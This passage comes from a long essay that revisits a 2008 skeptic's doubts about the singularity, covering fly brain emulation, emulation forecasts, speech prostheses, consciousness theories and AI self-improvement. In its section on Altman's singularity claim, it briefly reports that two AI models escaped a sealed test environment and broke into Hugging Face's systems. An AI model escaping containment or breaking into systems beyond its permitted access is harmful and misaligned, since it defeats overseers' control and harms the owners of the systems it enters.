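Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it. In a real brain, many neurons fire all the time, and a cell can activate others by inhibiting the cells that suppress them. This is probably why the model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom. The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical junctions between them, long-range chemical signals, hunger and learning. Chemical signals that bypass synapses may help explain why nobody has built a satisfactory simulation of a worm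 after forty years with its connectome. Missing data is another reason, since researchers have recorded at most about half of a worm's neurons at once, and fewer than a third when the worm is free to crawl.

Shiu and colleagues built this model without knowing the fly's neural code, which supports Hanson's side of the argument. But they did need to know which neurons detect sugar and which one moves the proboscis. They chose feeding and grooming partly because earlier experimenters had identified the neurons at both ends of those circuits. Nobody has a comparable list of neurons for most of what a human brain does.

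### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, put this model into a virtual body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the result was "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The 91 percent figure comes from Shiu and colleagues, whose model had no body. It measures how often their predictions about neurons and circuits were right, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

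Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. In the demonstration, the fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The walking comes from separate control programs that learned to imitate real flies. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body, and Eon used a handful of them to tell these programs when to turn, move forward or groom. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should act. The company calls the activity of the fly's visual system "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Andregg himself noted that the fly cannot form long-term memories.

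Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington answered with *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected a model based on the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, but worms have no legs, so most of the skill presumably came from the trained network. One reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have contributed a useful rhythm. Another wanted the team to try a random network in place of the worm model. Whether or not the worm's wiring helped, a lifelike walk is poor evidence that anyone has copied a brain.

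The comparison is somewhat unfair to Eon, because its fly contains feeding and grooming circuits that Philip Shiu and colleagues had checked against real flies. But Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Carboncopies Foundation responded to the announcement by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

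Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, had already distinguished simulations, which produce the right outputs by any means, from emulations, which produce them through the same internal causes as the original. Their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, says that even a minimal emulation must represent different cell types. Eon's fly doesn't meet this requirement because it treats all its neurons as identical.

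### When might a human emulation arrive?

Horgan was right that computing power would not be the main difficulty. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of the brain's normal speed. But they had guessed the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a human-scale model properly would take about 10¹⁹ operations a second, a thousand times the popular estimate that Horgan discussed. Moving data between chips fast enough is a harder engineering problem than doing the calculations.

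According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, modelers' greatest shortage is experimental data. Recording has improved enormously since McNaughton's 50 electrodes, and researchers can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. That is still little more than 1 percent of the neurons in its brain, and the methods that reach so many cells are too slow to catch every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain cell by cell in the foreseeable future. Modelers would therefore have to infer how most cells behave from their structure and chemistry, using rules learned from flies and fish.

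Schons, who led the project behind that review, expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he suggests about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. He admits that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His budget also looks optimistic next to his own estimate that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at roughly current prices. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain simulation a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away.

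These forecasts are for emulating a generic human brain. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, so the first emulations would have no particular person's memories or personality. Copying a specific person, as Kurzweil hoped to do, would be a further step, and Schons gives no date for it.

### Reading speech and strengthening memories

Horgan also doubted that anyone could read thoughts from a living brain. Speech prostheses have since done a limited version of this. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the motor cortex of a man who could barely speak intelligibly because of a nerve disease. He tried to say sentences that appeared on a screen, and after 30 minutes of recordings the system could recognize 50 words. With more training, it reached 97.5 percent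 accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. He used it to hold conversations at about 32 words a minute, compared with about five letters a minute for the best interface that Nordmann cited in 2008.

The system works without a general neural code because the researchers know what the man is trying to say during training. A program looks for statistical links between his brain activity and the sounds in each sentence, and a language model then picks the most likely words. It doesn't matter why a neuron fires more for one sound than another, as long as it keeps doing so. When the signals drift, the program has to adjust.

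This is a small version of McNaughton's personal dictionary, and it counts partly for Horgan and partly against him. The links are specific to one person and need regular updating, as McNaughton expected. But McNaughton had imagined recording all of someone's neurons for years, and a useful dictionary of speech took a few hundred electrodes and half an hour. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, went further and decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. Speech is an unusually easy case, though, because researchers can ask for a particular sentence and know when it begins, while they can't ask a patient to recall every childhood memory on cue.

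Writing to the brain has made slower progress. Theodore Berger, whose memory chips Horgan described in 2004, worked with Robert Hampson and colleagues on a test in epilepsy patients. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018) describes the test. They modeled how activity in one part of a patient's hippocampus predicted activity in the next when the patient remembered a picture. They then stimulated the second area with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at new pictures, and memory improved by about 35 percent.

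In a 2024 follow-up, Brent Roeder and colleagues tried to stimulate patterns associated with categories such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in 22 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and about a third of those changes were for the worse. The devices in both studies acted on memories of pictures the patients were seeing and could not insert a memory of something a patient had never seen, so Horgan's doubts about instant knowledge through implants still hold.

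### No agreed code and no agreed theory of consciousness

Neuroscientists have not settled on a neural code, and some now question whether they should be looking for one. Romain Brette (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argued that the coding metaphor is misleading. A neuron in the visual cortex may fire faster when a line tilts to a certain angle, but its firing also changes with the line's contrast. An experimenter who holds the contrast fixed can work out the angle from the spikes, but the rest of the brain isn't told that the contrast is fixed. Brette preferred to think of spikes as actions that affect other cells, and eventually the body and the world, rather than as messages to be decoded.

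If Brette is right, Horgan's problem of the neural code may have no solution of the kind he wanted. That would be only a limited setback for uploading, since an emulation tries to reproduce the effects of one cell on another. Critics replied that "coding" is still a useful description of what experimenters measure, and the success of speech decoders supports their view.

Koch doubts that the neural code is universal, but he is confident that scientists will crack it. Both views can be right if researchers solve the code for one brain area and one task at a time, as they have begun to do with speech and with the barn owl's hearing. This would take a long time, and there may never be a single breakthrough that completes it.

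Koch was too optimistic about consciousness. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and in 2023 he gave Chalmers the wine. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) then tested two leading theories against each other. They were integrated information theory, which Koch and Tononi defended in 2008, and global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when a network involving the front of the brain broadcasts it widely.

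Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and the team measured brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was visible. The researchers did not find this synchronization, though activity in some of those areas did last as long as the picture. The broadcasting theory predicted a fresh burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. Each theory got some predictions right, and the results did not rule out either theory or favor one over the other.

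The choice between the broadcasting theory and integrated information theory matters to anyone who hopes to survive as software. On the broadcasting theory, an emulation that processed information as the brain does should be conscious. Koch has argued since 2008 that under integrated information theory, even a perfect simulation on an ordinary computer would experience almost nothing, because consciousness depends on the machine's physical structure, not the program it runs. If he is right, an upload could pass every test of memory and personality while having little or no conscious experience.

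## Did smarter machines have to wait for the neural code?

Neuroscientists still haven't agreed on what the neural code is, yet machines have become far more capable since 2008. Whether this counts against Horgan depends on what he was denying, and his essay is less clear about that than its tone suggests.

### What the essay denied

Horgan's conclusion dismissed the singularity as a whole, with no exception for intelligent machines, but the singularity he described was narrower. He wrote in the essay that it comes in many versions, most of which involve "bionic brain boosting", first through chips in the brain and later through uploading. In *Science Cult*, Horgan (2009) wrote that singularitarians used the word "singularity" for "a radical transformation of consciousness". Horgan attached Vinge's date of 2030 to the merging of people with machines, but Vinge gave that date for greater-than-human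 intelligence by any of five routes. Even for the route through interfaces between people and computers, Vinge gave the example of a head-up display connected to a search engine and mathematical software, which requires no implant.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers traces the idea of machines that build ever smarter machines to the statistician I. J. Good. Good's 1965 argument does not depend on reading a brain. He observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can.

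Horgan had much less to say about that possibility. He recalled that Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had predicted half a century earlier that computers would exceed human intelligence within a generation. He also described a plan, which he attributed to singularitarians, to reverse engineer the brain's software, use its programming tricks to make computers smarter, and only later upload anyone. Smarter machines would have to wait for the neural code too if that were the only way to build them, but Horgan never argued that it was. He argued in detail against early uploading and powerful brain implants but expressed only a general suspicion of artificial intelligence, and his conclusion covered all three.

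### Training without decoding

Some people did expect progress to come from simulating the brain. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, describes a talk that Dharmendra Modha of IBM gave at the Singularity Summit in San Jose that October. Modha said his laboratory had simulated a whole rat brain at a tenth of its normal speed, and he expected to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018. In 2024, the Fudan University model, with its guessed wiring, ran at 1/120 of full speed. By then artificial intelligence had advanced by another method.

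Developers don't need to know how a brain stores the meaning of a word to train the large language models behind today's chatbots. These models are artificial neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the one that came next. If p was 1/2, the error is 1 bit, and if p was 1/100, it is about 6.6 bits. A program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

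AI researchers don't fully know how a neural network stores what it learns either. City Journal's *Something Like Fire* quotes the AI scientist Sam Bowman on the numbers inside ChatGPT: "we just have no idea what any of it means." Researchers can now interpret some of those numbers, but they built the machines before they could do so.

Neuroscience did contribute the rough idea of layers of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience. In their 2008 article, Koch and Tononi described vision systems of this kind, built by Tomaso Poggio of MIT, that learned to categorize photographs about as well as the best systems of the day. The systems were brittle, and performed worse if the test moved from cloudy New England to sunny Southern California. Still, Poggio had borrowed from the brain's general layout without decoding its signals.

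### The markers of 2008

The simplest of the special report's statements about what machines could not yet do came from Minsky. According to Horgan, he acknowledged that the most powerful computers lacked a toddler's common sense and could not tell cats from dogs unless someone programmed them "explicitly and painstakingly" to do so. This was slightly too strong even then, given Poggio's work. It is now out of date, and separating photographs of cats and dogs has become a beginner's exercise in machine learning. Experts underestimated how fast this would happen. According to The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, Poggio himself said in the fall of 2014 that computers able to interpret images on their own were at least 20 years away, and Google released a program that did it a month later.

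Koch and Tononi proposed a harder test, meant to measure consciousness. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man* that shows a gunman, a man with raised arms and shelves of bottles. The machine should conclude that this is a liquor-store robbery. It should also be able to say what is missing from the scene, such as a getaway car, and explain that the second man has his hands up because the first is pointing a gun at him. A machine would count as being as conscious as a person only if a human judge could not tell its answers from a person's for any scene. Koch and Tononi expected programs that label thousands of common objects very soon, but thought such a program might raise a false alarm over a five-year-old with a toy pistol. The blog Conscious Entities (2008) agreed that the picture test would be effective.

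General-purpose chatbots now accept photographs and do most of what Koch and Tononi asked. They usually identify correctly the gist of a scene, the objects in it and the reasons for people's actions. They also make mistakes a person would not, and no finite set of pictures could show that a machine would succeed with every scene.

Even a perfect score would not persuade Koch and Tononi today, since under their theory an ordinary computer could give all the right answers while experiencing almost nothing. The picture test was always an indirect measure. Tononi acknowledged in 2008 that researchers could calculate integrated information only for very simple systems. In *A Test for Consciousness*, the 2011 version of the proposal in Scientific American, Koch and Tononi again offered a picture puzzle as the practical alternative to measuring a machine's wiring. This time the machine had to answer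 "What's wrong with this picture?"

The NESS (2011), a skeptics' blog, objected that different systems might produce the same answer by different processes, so nobody could infer the process from the answer. Scientific American's *Testing for Consciousness in Machines* mentioned in passing that psychologists had used a nearly identical test to find out how far the unconscious mind can solve such puzzles. To the extent that it can, a correct answer is poor evidence of consciousness in people as well as machines.

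By 2017 Koch and Tononi were writing about neuromorphic machines, whose circuits physically resemble a brain's. Engineering Ethics Blog (2017) quotes their conclusion that such a machine, "if highly conscious", would have a right to its own life. Discussing a later article by Koch, Engineering Ethics Blog (2019) concludes that a machine could pass every conversational test and still feel nothing, but leaves open whether any machine does feel. Many AI researchers reject integrated information theory and need not agree that today's models have no experience, but they too would need better evidence of experience than a good description of a robbery.

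Brooks listed his four markers as abilities that any machine with general, humanlike intelligence must have, not as tests of consciousness.

| Ability | Level Brooks required | Machines in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | A 2-year-old's | Met for most photographs, less certain for a robot in an unfamiliar home |
| Language | A 4-year-old's | Far exceeded |
| Manual dexterity | A 6-year-old's | Probably not met |
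| Social understanding | An 8-year-old's | Good in written conversation, unclear in person |

In the skeptical University of Sydney article *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) conceded that a model will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract or explaining a diagnosis with empathy. They added that AI is hopeless at some things any child can do.

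Manual dexterity is probably the best example. Gordon Moore explained his skepticism in 2008 by pointing out that people can manipulate their fingers, and he did not see how machines would close that gap, even if they became intellectually more capable than people. He may have been right, partly because of how developers train models. The internet supplies vast amounts of text and pictures, but it has no comparable record of what a hand feels, or how hard it presses, as it ties a shoelace. Brooks expected robots with dexterous hands by the middle of the century, so their absence now does not contradict him.

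Social understanding is harder to judge. At the 2008 summit, Cynthia Breazeal of MIT showed a video of a robot called Leonardo that inferred what people believed, recognized when they were mistaken, and acted on those inferences. Chatbots can follow stories about mistaken beliefs in far more varied situations, but an eight-year-old also has to work out what people believe from their faces and tones of voice in a noisy playground. Brooks suspected that machines would not have all four abilities before 2030, and he could still be right.

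### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Good's argument requires machines to take over the work of designing machines, and they already do some of it. Even Riemer and Peter accept that models help improve parts of their own systems. The models generate training data, tune prompts (the written instructions a model receives), and write and run code for the software around them.

Such help probably speeds up the research, but how much depends on the work left for people. Suppose AI did a fraction f of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would then go 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so if AI did half the work, the pace would double. The real gain would be smaller, since people would have to check the results. A runaway would require AI to do nearly all the work, because as long as people do a tenth of it at the old speed, research can go at most ten times as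 fast.

### Altman's claim to be in the singularity

On July 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Riemer and Peter replied that Altman was wrong because today's systems don't improve themselves or surpass human intelligence.

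Riemer and Peter first argued that a model's parameters stay fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and a smarter one would need another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of specialized chips. This is true of each model, but Good and Vinge were writing about successive generations of machines. A model that helps design a better successor contributes to that process even if its own parameters never change. Riemer and Peter's stronger point was that people still start and direct each round.

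They also denied that people and machines are climbing a single ladder of intelligence. Human intelligence, they argued, belongs to a living body with needs of its own, whereas a model between prompts is only "a static mathematical object". In 2008, Vinge had already used Hanson's image of a shoreline around the tasks that only people can do. These tasks once formed a continent, and by the end of the 1990s they were an archipelago. The image allows a comparison of what people and machines can do without ranking minds on one scale.

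AI may take longer to master some tasks than others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They called AI transformative, expected it to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argued that the pace of its effects would depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. The economy is consistent with this so far. World output has not started doubling within weeks or months, as it would in Hanson's version of the singularity.

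In 1993 Vinge described the singularity as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Research in which people still start and direct each round falls well short of that, so Altman spoke too soon. He could still be describing its early stages, though, and Vinge's deadline is more than three years away.

Kurzweil expects his version of the singularity around 2045. In a passage quoted in a Publishers Weekly review of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that people "aided by superhuman AI" will then extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. This reverses the order in the plan Horgan described, because smarter machines come first and help people work out how to connect with the brain.

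### Horgan's later views

Horgan took his doubts to the singularitarians at their October 2008 summit. Wood recounts that Horgan listed fields in which progress had been flat instead of exponential: nuclear fusion, ending infectious diseases, President Nixon's "war on cancer", gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness. He also told the audience that their rhetoric suited religion better than science and risked damaging science's reputation. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially, but replied that those that become information sciences do, and that medicine was becoming one.

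Horgan's list was a good answer to anyone who expected Moore's Law to cure disease on schedule, but a much weaker one to forecasts about artificial intelligence, which is itself an information technology. Kurzweil's reply was also weak, since a digital record of a disease is not a treatment for it. Horgan was no less critical after the exchange, and in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* (2010) he called the summit "a revival meeting for the faithful".

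Horgan also tended to treat Kurzweil's version of the singularity as the whole idea. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he admitted that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky, a theorist of human and artificial intelligence, had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. Horgan had since come to see Yudkowsky as a stubbornly original thinker.

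Horgan once thought a flexible, supersmart machine was only a matter of time, as he recalled in *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (*Scientific American*, 2020). He had edited a 1984 *IEEE Spectrum* article by the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth. When Horgan tracked him down years later and asked how his predictions had held up, Hayes-Roth laughed and told him, "You've got a mean streak."

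The 2020 column went further than the 2008 essay. Horgan cited a review that found only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code, and an analysis of 40 AI start-ups that found many of them less valuable to society than the hype suggested. These were reasonable complaints about the field at the time. But he ended with what he called his guess and his hope, that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence", because the human mind remained as mysterious as ever. This reasoning repeats the assumption behind his case against uploading, that people must understand a mind before they can build something that does the same work. Language models are strong evidence against that assumption.

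After ChatGPT appeared, Horgan focused on its unreliability. In an October 2023 post that Mind Matters quotes, he reported AI entrepreneur Erik Larson's view that ChatGPT makes things up when asked to explain itself, and that this flaw is "fatal" because nobody can predict when it will happen. Made-up answers are still a problem, though some models produce far fewer than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the strongest models available, so the flaw has not been fatal to progress.

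Horgan has also come to worry about what the technology will do. He told Stevens News, published by the institute where he directs the Center for Science Writings, that ChatGPT was fun but that he was more worried about the downside. His website lists columns titled "The Singularity Cult" (October 2025) and "I Hate AI!" (March 2026), so he still seems critical of both subjects. In January 2026 the "brouhaha" over AI prompted him to repost his old profile of Minsky. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) recalled that before they met in 1993, colleagues had warned him against asking too bluntly about the field's "falling fortunes".

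Horgan (2026) began his column *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* with a science-fiction novel about superintelligent spaceships. He asked what such a machine would think about, leaving aside whether anyone could build one. He supposed that it would eventually try to explain why there is something rather than nothing, fail, and "go bonkers". He based this partly on a 1981 drug trip in which he became a cosmic computer at the end of time, and he allowed that he could be wrong. He did not withdraw his 2020 prediction that machines will never equal human intelligence.
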